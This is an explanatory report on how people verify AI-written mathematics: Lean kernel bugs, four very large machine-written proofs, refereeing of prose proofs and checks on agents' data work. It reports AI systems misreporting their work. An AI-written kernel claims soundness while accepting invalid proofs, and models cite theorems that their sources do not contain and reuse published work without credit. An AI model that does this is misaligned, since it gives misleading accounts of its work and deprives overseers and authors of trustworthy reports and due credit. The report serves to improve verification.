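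lean4lean is partially verified. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, presents it as the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official kernel. It is written in Lean itself, so its developers can use Lean to prove that it behaves correctly. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib. But it had the Collatz bug too, because its handling of inductive types was adapted from the official kernel's. Two programs can have different authors and languages and still share a mistake if one was copied from the other.

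The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on a common set of proofs, 97 invalid and 150 valid. Breitner (2026) counted five kernels there in February. By November there were 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, including kernels written in COBOL and TeX. The arena ranks kernels first by how few invalid proofs they accept, which makes sense because rejecting a valid proof wastes time, while an accepted invalid one may go unnoticed.

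The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the November round. con-leche and con-ron each rejected 94 and gave no verdict on the other three, so neither accepted an invalid proof. They also gave no verdict on six of the valid proofs, which means a user may occasionally get no answer from them.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel that Claude Code wrote without human programming. It calls the kernel "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the kernel accepted two invalid test proofs. An AI-written kernel can be a useful extra check but should not be the deciding one.

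A perfect score shows only that a kernel avoids the errors the testers have thought of. Before somebody reported the Collatz bug, Lean's official kernel would have passed a test suite that didn't check for it. The test suite's maintainers therefore ask for more invalid proofs to add.

There is little reason to check an important proof with only one kernel, because running extra kernels takes little compute compared with finding a proof. In the arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, con-leche 17 and con-ron under 10.

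### Two readings of the Collatz episode

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works. Fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs, and a current copy of nanoda, the independent kernel, would have rejected the proof. The developers fixed the official kernel in an hour. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues more generally that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language.

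*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is more worried. It describes its author's bet, which someone has taken the other side of, that within a year a false Lean proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny. The post admits that the Collatz proof is not an example, since anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. Kumar also had a reason to draw attention to the episode because, according to the post, it was part of the launch of a company that uses Candle, a verified proof checker Kumar helped to write.

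The evidence supports de Moura's claim that the kernel is easy to repair. The bug was in code that no ordinary proof reaches, and the fix was small enough to write in an hour. His argument about needing two bugs is weaker, because in September Selsam's second bug got the same false proof past both the official kernel and nanoda. Programmers who implement the same rules independently can overlook the same case. A verified kernel is therefore worth including, because its specification has to cover the cases that programmers forget.

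The hour also started only when Gopinathan reported the bug, three days after Kumar had published the proof. A disproof of a famous conjecture gets attention immediately, but if the false result had been an unremarkable lemma that everyone expected to be true, people might have built on it for months. A prover could produce thousands of such lemmas, and nobody would have a particular reason to doubt any of them. So people need to keep looking for kernel bugs, and AI has made that search much more productive.

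After a kernel bug is fixed, the practical step for someone who has already accepted a machine-written proof is to check it again. If the repaired kernel accepts the same proof, the bug did not affect it. Rechecking requires keeping the proof and a record of the versions of Lean and of every kernel that checked it. A claim that a proof was "verified in Lean" is hard to act on when another bug is found if it gives no version number.

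### What the strictest check still assumes

Suppose comparator accepts a proof with every available kernel. The manual lists six things that the user is still relying on.

One assumption behind any proof checked in Lean is that Lean's logic is sound. Verifying the kernel does not remove this assumption, because it shows only that the program follows the logic's rules. Lean cannot prove its own logic sound either, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

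The user also assumes that comparator passes the right data to the kernels, that the sandbox confines any hostile code, and that whoever ran the tool met its stated requirements. These are ordinary software and security assumptions. Running the check on a separate machine with nothing valuable on it reduces the damage if the sandbox fails.

The fifth assumption is that no single bug affects all the kernels. Such a bug could be in a library the kernels share. Lean 4.34.0 does not build with old versions of GMP, a widely used library for calculating with large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean produce unsound results. Kernels that use different arithmetic code are a better safeguard than kernels that share a library.

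The trusted statement may contain a human error or be presented misleadingly. The manual specifically recommends examining custom notation, and some external checkers can print the statement in a raw form that is unaffected by notation changes in the source file.

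## How people directed and checked four very large machine-written proofs

Even after a proof passes the strictest check, someone still has to vouch that its formal statement matches the intended theorem. In 2026, AI systems wrote four Lean proofs so long that the statement may be the only part most mathematicians read. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification of finite simple groups formalized arguments published decades earlier. The other two, of the Riemann hypothesis and of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, settled open questions.

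### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. In September, Anthropic released a formal proof with 13 million lines of Lean, which its Claude agents had written in 11 days. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them.

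According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. After that they offered encouragement and occasional priorities, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The agents needed so little direction because they could build on earlier human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, took the opening steps from Kevin Buzzard's formalization project at Imperial College London, and adapted 106 files from that project and a related one.

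The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. The team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It keeps every theorem statement in one shared graph that shows which statements each proof relies on. Agents can look up what is still unproved and choose something to prove without remembering the project's history. The platform also stores statements separately from proofs, which speeds up compilation, and describes each statement in ordinary language so that agents can find results to reuse.

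Agents did most of the mathematical supervision too. Before an agent started proving a statement, others usually checked that the statement was true as written. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. These reviews saved time, but the correctness of the result depends on the kernel's check rather than on the reviews.

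The agents were bad at predicting how long the work would take. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, they took just over two hours to finish a step they had expected to take weeks. One agent underestimated a lemma, giving it a few days, and another noticed that it depended on a result that was expected to take months. A person setting a budget for such a run should give these forecasts little weight and look at the graph instead.

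On the evening of 17 August, Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved. The platform compiles each proof separately, assuming the statements that proof relies on, so the proofs of two theorems that relied on each other would both compile even though neither theorem had been proved. When a team member asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was formalized, an agent replied that it was proved on the platform but still needed an independent recheck, including a check for circular dependencies.

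The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later they built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem uses any `sorry` or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. It also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version, so a poor intermediate definition cannot weaken the conclusion. Finally, comparator confirmed the statement, and the independent kernel nanoda accepted every declaration.

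The remaining work was to turn the proof into mathematics that other people can use. After reviewing the proof, Buzzard called such machine formalizations robust enough to build on. Two weeks later, Claude was less positive about its own work, noting that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. Several famous theorems, including Mazur's, appear only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, so it would be wrong to cite the project as a formalization of the general versions.

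The code also takes a lot of work to maintain. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, the release that included July's kernel repairs, changed 7,620 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual fixes. A clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. Buzzard and Claude can both be right, since Buzzard was impressed that the agents' own results were sound enough to support further layers of proof, and Claude was describing the code a maintainer would take over.

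### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are products of primes. By the classification, each is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a member of one of 16 infinite families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's agents formalized it in 24 days and 43.1 million lines.

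People contributed far more here than in the Fermat run. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and publish the blueprint that the agents received at the start. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), staff had divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. A lead agent broke up the difficult arguments while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean. When an agent needed a result that had not yet been proved, it handed it to another agent to prove. The agents wrote code faster than Lean could recheck the files that depended on it, so Axiom's engineers had to build a distributed cache during the run.

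The agents recorded hundreds of discrepancies in the published papers. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were substantial. The most serious one concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which helps show that the list is complete.

*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) presents a theorem that lists the unbalanced groups. An involution is an element t of a group G that is not the identity but gives the identity when applied twice, like a half-turn. Its centralizer, C(t), contains every element that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after t. O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements, where a normal subgroup is one by which a group can be divided. G is unbalanced if, for at least one involution t, O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G).

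Axiom had chosen John Walter's 1986 proof of this theorem as its source. Walter's argument needs a certain family of groups to be closed, meaning that a particular operation never produces a group outside the family. The agents found a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), for which the operation produces a group that the family explicitly excludes. The theorem is true, but the proof that mathematicians had relied on for 40 years was invalid.

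A later proof existed, but using it would have required formalizing many new results. Axiom's team instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the group theorists who had worked on the original classification. The mathematicians devised another route based on a theory Solomon put forward in 1976, and the agents proved the new theorem it required. Samoilova (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, also notes that specialists who knew the original proof took part. Lean could establish that the old argument had a gap, but choosing a practical repair took people who knew the wider literature.

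Lean's kernel checked every step of the finished proof. Confirming that the formal statement is right is harder than it was for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement lists all the finite simple groups and so depends on a correct definition of each family and each exception. On 10 October the agents proved that the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptions, is a simple group, which is evidence that its definition is correct. People also have to work through the errors in the published papers, and Axiom is consulting group theorists on a list of these errors for general use.

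### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The mathematician Levent Alpöge directed Claude to a proof, which became public in November as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules.

No published proof existed to guide the agents or the people checking them. But the question was exceptionally well defined, since Mathlib already had a formal statement:

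```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there but Lean has to assign it one, as it does for division by zero. A number theorist can check these few lines and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function in an afternoon. With this as the trusted statement, a person has to read the same amount however long the proof is.

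Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof within about a day, using several kernels. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, published an independent log of the verification. Readers would need such a log to repeat the check after another kernel bug.

Verifying the proof did not explain why the theorem is true. One of the proof's authors says he has not mastered the mathematics around it. Readers can learn why Fermat's Last Theorem is true from Wiles and the literature that followed, but mathematicians still have to write that literature for the Riemann hypothesis, starting from the code.

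### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree closely with experiment. They have long lacked a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Such a proof is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

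OpenAI proved existence for the pure theory, which contains the particles that carry the strong nuclear force but no matter. People gave its models the problem and an unfinished strategy that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The models produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to company dates quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* by Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and is a severe critic of the project. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but kept the proof private.

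Instead it asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form a committee. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the other members as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On 9 November, the five announced that OpenAI had proved the existence of the pure theory. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, their main task was to check that the formalization, about a million lines of Lean, matched the problem.

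Jaffe was well placed to judge this because he helped found the Clay Institute and wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten. The committee was less independent in its choice of AI model. HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* reports that its members used OpenAI's own model, Astra, to help them understand the code. This does not affect the kernel's result, but a model from another company would have been better for helping them decide what the statement meant.

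Woit disputes that meaning in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official description rules out "weak existence", a limit that comes from a compactness argument alone. Such an argument shows that a series of approximations has at least one limit, but not that it has only one. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, for example, has two such limits, 0 and 1. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* notes that OpenAI's paper does not prove the infinite-volume limit unique. Woit concludes that the company has not solved the first half of the prize problem.

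The exclusion has an exception for proofs that also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap or the axioms of quantum field theory. Woit says that OpenAI has shown nothing comparable to a mass gap. The committee says that the result meets the standard formulations of the existence problem. Readers who know both Lean and field theory can look up which properties the formal theorem includes, so the disagreement is about whether those properties are enough, which a kernel cannot resolve.

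The committee's approval also does not cover everything OpenAI announced. The company said it had constructed a theory that includes quarks and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. The committee later released assessments of this work, but Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes them as highly incomplete. Anyone citing the announcement should cite only the pure theory.

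The private review was controversial. Earlier in October, OpenAI had published more than 700 AI-generated proofs in a single day, and it wanted to avoid another release that nobody could digest. The committee wanted to check an unexpected claim before distributing it. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at New York University, argued that an open review would have been quicker, and the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication. Within hours of the code's release, other groups began producing their own explanations with AI agents.

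The critics have the better case where a formal proof exists. People had been able to check the much longer Riemann proof in about a day because it was public. The Yang–Mills statement needed slower expert reading, but the committee could still have done that with the code public. OpenAI had already announced the result, so withholding the proof did not protect anyone from a mistaken claim.

The table sets out the four cases in the same order.

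| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups | Riemann hypothesis | Yang–Mills existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million | 17 million | About 1 million |
| What people supplied | A one-line goal and a few priorities, with a published proof to follow | A detailed plan, engineering, and a new route around a faulty proof | Alpöge's direction, with a statement already in Mathlib | The problem and Balaban's unfinished strategy |
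| What the agents did | Wrote, reviewed and proved the intermediate statements | Translated the papers, found their errors and proved a missing theorem | Wrote the proof under direction | Wrote a proof in prose, then a Lean version |
| How people checked the result | Full rebuild, comparator and nanoda | Lean's kernel, with experts consulted on the faulty proof | Lean and Mathlib communities, several kernels, an independent log | Lean, with five physicists comparing the statement with the problem |
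| What remained for people | Making the code readable and general | Correcting the published record | Explaining the proof | Explaining it, crediting earlier work and settling whether it meets the prize text |

### Correct proofs that nobody yet understands

OpenAI's prose proof of the Yang–Mills result is 1,147 pages long, and the committee said it did not claim to understand the proof fully. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, described the result as certainty without clarity. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades, so a proof that it exists changes little for them. Witten called the proof a very important milestone but did not expect it to affect how physicists work. The ideas behind the proof might affect their work if people can extract them and apply them to the mass gap.

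A prose proof released with a Lean proof may not explain why the Lean proof works. In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

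This seems to weaken one of Woit's complaints, that the Yang–Mills assessments mainly check whether the Lean agrees with the text. The Navier–Stokes case shows that someone has to check this before the text can serve as an explanation. But the check is only a first step, because the Lean and the text can agree on every claim and both be incomprehensible.

### Credit

A kernel doesn't record who thought of a step, so a proof can pass every check without crediting the people whose ideas it uses. The committee's November report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the earlier human work had not received proper credit. Witten thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the construction by the 1990s, which suggests that much of the strategy already existed.

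OpenAI's announcement also raised a question about credit for priority, because Alpöge and the mathematician Ethan Sussman had already been working on Yang–Mills theory in public. They had posted a manuscript of about a thousand pages on the three-dimensional case and said they had a four-dimensional proof, though in tens of thousands of unchecked pages. There is no evidence that OpenAI used their work, but a company that works privately can read a public project without revealing its own progress, which gives researchers a reason to share less.

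Recording sources during a project is much easier than reconstructing them afterwards. Axiom's blueprint draws on 139 papers and books, and its online map shows which statements came from each one. Anthropic credited the projects whose files its agents had adapted. An organisation starting a long run can require the agents to record a source for every statement they take from the literature. These records would still miss ideas that a model absorbed in training and reproduces without attribution, so an expert in the field should also check the list of sources for omissions.

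### Formal acceptance

Institutions have their own rules for accepting proofs, and these require more than correctness. Under the rules the Clay Institute adopted in 2018, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it, so no proof published in 2026 can win a prize before 2028. Троицкий вариант — Наука, in its article on Yang–Mills, still counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as unsolved, all but the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman finished posting his proof of that conjecture in 2003, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

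The waiting period was meant to give experts time to find mistakes. A hidden mistake is now much less likely in a proof like that of the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short statement and was checked by several independent kernels. Two years is still a reasonable time for people to learn what the proof contains and for disputes over credit to surface. In the Yang–Mills case, it would also give the institute time to decide whether the formal theorem answers its question. The prize problem will stay open in any case until somebody proves the mass gap.

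Mathlib has different priorities, because its volunteers must maintain whatever they accept. Its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI system wrote for them, and nobody could honestly claim to understand 13 million lines. The Fermat proof would also fail many of Mathlib's automatic checks, including the limit on file length, which more than 900 files exceed. Mathlib already had over 2,600 contributions waiting in mid-2026. Claude itself suggested that people develop the most useful parts afresh, such as the theory of modular curves, and consult the machine's files as a reference.

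## Checking AI proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

The four very large proofs came with Lean code, so Lean's kernel could check whether they were valid. Many AI proofs are only a few pages of text and formulas, and an expert has to decide whether each step follows. A missing step in prose can look like any other sentence, whereas in Lean it causes an error or leaves a `sorry`.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems. One problem asked whether a randomly disturbed heat equation has at most one distribution that stays the same over time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, but at the decisive step it cited a result as holding everywhere when the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning with a negligible set of possible exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the central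 difficulty of the problem. The specialist referees rejected the proof, but a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 of the answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then discarded those they could see were wrong. Most were not specialists in the problem they were grading and they worked quickly, so some of their judgements may be unreliable. Specialists examined the remaining candidates.

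The team graded 200 answers that the AI verifier had passed and left another 12 unclassified as ambiguous. Of the 200, 137 (more than two-thirds) were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question as Erdős meant it. Nobody graded the answers the verifier rejected, so it is unknown how many of those were correct.

The 50 answers that were correct but missed the point often resulted from ambiguous terms. Nobody had told Aletheia the website's conventions, so it sometimes read a word such as "convolution" in a different, equally valid sense. Problem 75 was harder to diagnose because Erdős himself had misstated it in a paper, which the website copied accurately. Aletheia solved the misstated problem, which was non-trivial, and outside experts then pointed out the error. A formal proof would not have exposed it, as problem 480 showed.

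Of the 13 useful answers, five were published solutions that Aletheia had found, three were solutions it had apparently rediscovered, and five seemed new, though three of those solved only part of a problem. The experts spent longer searching the literature and settling what each question meant than checking the proofs. Before they did that searching and interpretation, nine results had seemed new. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the remaining five was worth a paper by itself, though a generalisation of one later became a paper.

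These results describe a system from the end of 2025. By September 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* had concluded that a current system can resolve open problems of genuine mathematical interest by itself, with a budget of $300 per problem and every solution formally verified. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October came from trying an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems. Aletheia's 6.5% rate of useful answers therefore doesn't indicate what current systems can do, but its experience with misread questions and forgotten papers is still relevant, because a better proof does not fix either.

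### First Proof

First Proof, a project that a group of mathematicians launched in February 2026, avoids much of this trouble. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them in their own research but not yet published the solutions, so the organisers know what each question means and have a human proof for comparison. *First Proof* (2026) gives the project's aim as testing whether AI can solve research questions without an expert in the loop.

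The first round of First Proof had ten problems and lasted about a week. The rules forbade human mathematical input, but the organisers neither enforced them nor graded the entries. In the organisers' own tests, AI systems produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

The other entrants used very different amounts of human help:

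- OpenAI ran an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, passed text between the model and ChatGPT, and chose the best of several attempts. The company first thought six proofs were probably right, then withdrew its claim about problem 2.
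- Aletheia received the raw problems with no hints. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that a majority of the experts consulted accepted six solutions, but that the experts disagreed about problem 8.
- One person directed two copies of Claude and a Codex verifier for roughly 48 hours, as *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) records.
- Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, put "AI-solved" in quotation marks for their two solutions, which were still under audit, and warned that one prompt is not enough.

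Even a successful entry could contain a bad proof. Aletheia gave two answers to problem 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes one as valid and reports a "highly concealed, fatal error" in the other.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran four systems and gave each system one attempt per problem, with no further interaction. Thirty specialists met at Harvard and graded 39 anonymised solutions, with two or three referees for each. Seventeen passed, which meant they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and the organisers rejected 19. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls AI models many times to draft and check an answer) from a mainly academic team.

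The October round tested five systems in the same way. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and each problem was solved by at least one system, according to First Proof (2026).

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Each entrant | The organisers | The organisers |
| Human help | From none to repeated guidance | None | None |
| Who graded | No official graders | 30 specialists | 30 specialists |
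| Best graded result | None | ProofCouncil, 6 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's public model, one query per problem | Not graded | GPT-5.5 Pro, 5 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, 7 of 10 |
| Cost of ProofCouncil and the single queries | Not comparable | About $3,200 and $117 | $1,888 and $36 |

Each round used new problems, so the table can't measure progress exactly. In June, the organisers chose problems that several models had failed to solve in preliminary tests, and ProofCouncil lost one problem to a technical fault. Still, October's public models clearly did much better than February's.

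The October round also introduced negative marks for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Declining saves the checker work, because a blank answer doesn't need to be read. The entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, answered every problem, and every answer contained major errors.

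### How the proofs go wrong

The June referee reports describe errors that readers should look for. In one problem, the systems had to find the probabilities for which a weighted sum of coin flips reaches its average often enough. Two systems based their proofs on a lemma that they attributed to published papers that didn't contain it. The referees constructed a counterexample to one system's version of the lemma. Even a slightly weaker form of the other system's version would have settled an open conjecture, which should make readers suspicious of the claim that it was already known.

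None of the four systems solved a harder problem by the geometer Larry Guth. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper has no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. Another system proved a weaker theorem than the one asked for. On two other problems, a system tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer.

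The most common pattern was a proof that treated the routine steps carefully and gave very little detail on the hard one. In a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence), ProofCouncil's proof cited two sources for a crucial fact, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. Someone with little time should therefore start with the shortest justification in the proof and look up any citation that supports a difficult step.

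A correct proof can also fail to credit its sources. To solve a problem by Richard Schwartz, three systems adapted the proof in a paper he had published the year before. Two did not cite the paper, though they even reused its labels, and the third cited it only as background for another part. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected one of these proofs immediately if a person had submitted it. First Proof still passed all three because its referees were told not to fail correct mathematics for poor citations.

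Uncited borrowing is difficult to detect when the reader doesn't know the source. In February, two AI systems solved a problem contributed by the applied mathematician Tamara Kolda. Both used a published technique that Kolda's own solution did not, and neither cited it. Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that only the similarity of the two answers raised suspicion, and that finding the source took investigation. Citations had improved by October, but the referees still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

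Rediscovery can also mislead the people who announce results. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had instead found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

### A false claim that Buzzard missed

Kevin Buzzard describes a smaller case in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). Buzzard needed a Lean version of the theory of finite flat group schemes, a kind of generalised group, for the Imperial College project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Fable and ChatGPT read some classic papers and wrote an exposition in ordinary language. Buzzard read it, noticed nothing wrong, and gave it to Logos, a group developing a formalization tool.

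A day later, the group reported that one claim was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. The AI-written text had described a standard construction incorrectly. Buzzard was struck that the tool had proved the argument wrong rather than just failing to follow it. A referee who gets stuck can't always tell whether a proof is faulty or just badly explained. Here the counterexample settled the question, and Buzzard corrected the text.

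In July, another mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether group schemes always behave in the corresponding way. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI, and asked for a formal version.

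Fable produced a 1,076-line Lean proof in four hours. Buzzard took under five minutes to look through the code for anything that might damage the computer, confirm that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts, and compile the proof. Reading a proof written in ordinary mathematical language takes far longer. A referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week just to repair the write-up of one of ProofCouncil's June proofs, even though the proof's approach was correct.

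### Refereeing or formalizing

Some results need neither. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says, the map never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Fable, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

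```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone with algebra software can confirm this in seconds without knowing how the model found the map.

Most theorems have no such shortcut, and the two ways of checking them fail differently.

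| | Expert refereeing | Formalizing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Two or three specialists for each proof, and more time if the writing is poor | Mostly computing, plus an expert to read the statement |
| Delay | Two days for 39 solutions, once the organisers had brought 30 referees together | Four hours for the Grothendieck counterexample, several weeks for a result that needs missing theory |
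| What it can miss | A false lemma or a wrong citation in fluent text | A question that nobody meant to ask, an earlier solution, missing credit |
| What it adds | A view on whether the ideas are new and interesting | A proof that others can recheck without trusting the referee |

One objection to formal proof has weakened since January, when Feng and colleagues argued that it was a limited alternative because so little of the research literature exists in Lean. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Experts with early access checked the argument before the announcement. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the proof on the assumption that a deep theorem of number theory was true. That theorem takes over 100 pages to prove, and in 2025 Buzzard had considered formalizing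 it a fantasy. By 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had steered a model to a 1.2-million-line formalization without that assumption.

The intermediate version was already useful because it showed that the new argument, the part that needed checking, was correct if a long-accepted theorem was. Someone without the resources for a full formalization can ask for a partial one, as long as the published claim names every theorem it assumes.

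Refereeing alone cannot keep up with the volume. At First Proof's minimum of two referee reports per manuscript, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would have needed more than 1,400 reports. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs. Three is a lower bound on the number with errors, since few people had read the rest.

Authors can publish a formal proof together with an explanation written by a person. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reports that five journals had accepted articles in which mathematicians explain proofs that Axiom's system wrote in Lean. Feng and colleagues also want people to write the papers, because only a person can be accountable for the attributions. Once somebody has checked that the explanation matches the formal proof, a referee can spend less time on the logic and more on whether the result is new.

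Once an expert has settled what the question means, a prover can formalize the argument while the expert does other work. The search for earlier solutions can wait until the proof has compiled, since it would be wasted if the proof were wrong.

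## Checking an agent's data analysis and experiments

An author can settle doubts about a proof by formalizing it, but a proof assistant can't check an empirical claim, such as that cooled mouse brains recycle nucleotides. People have to confirm which data the agent used, rerun its code, trace each statement to a result, count the analyses the agent tried, test the conclusion on new data and verify the citations. Following this order saves work, since nobody needs to rerun an analysis that used the wrong dataset.

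Each check depends on material that an agent's developers may not release. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems, reading the papers in full and recording what each team had released.

| What the team disclosed | Systems | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) | Whether the analysis gives the reported numbers |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) | Whether the request favoured one answer |
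| How the system or its developers selected results | 16 (67%) | How many attempts lie behind the reported one |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) | What happened in that particular run, including which data it loaded |
| How anyone checked novelty | 9 (38%) | Whether the finding was already known |

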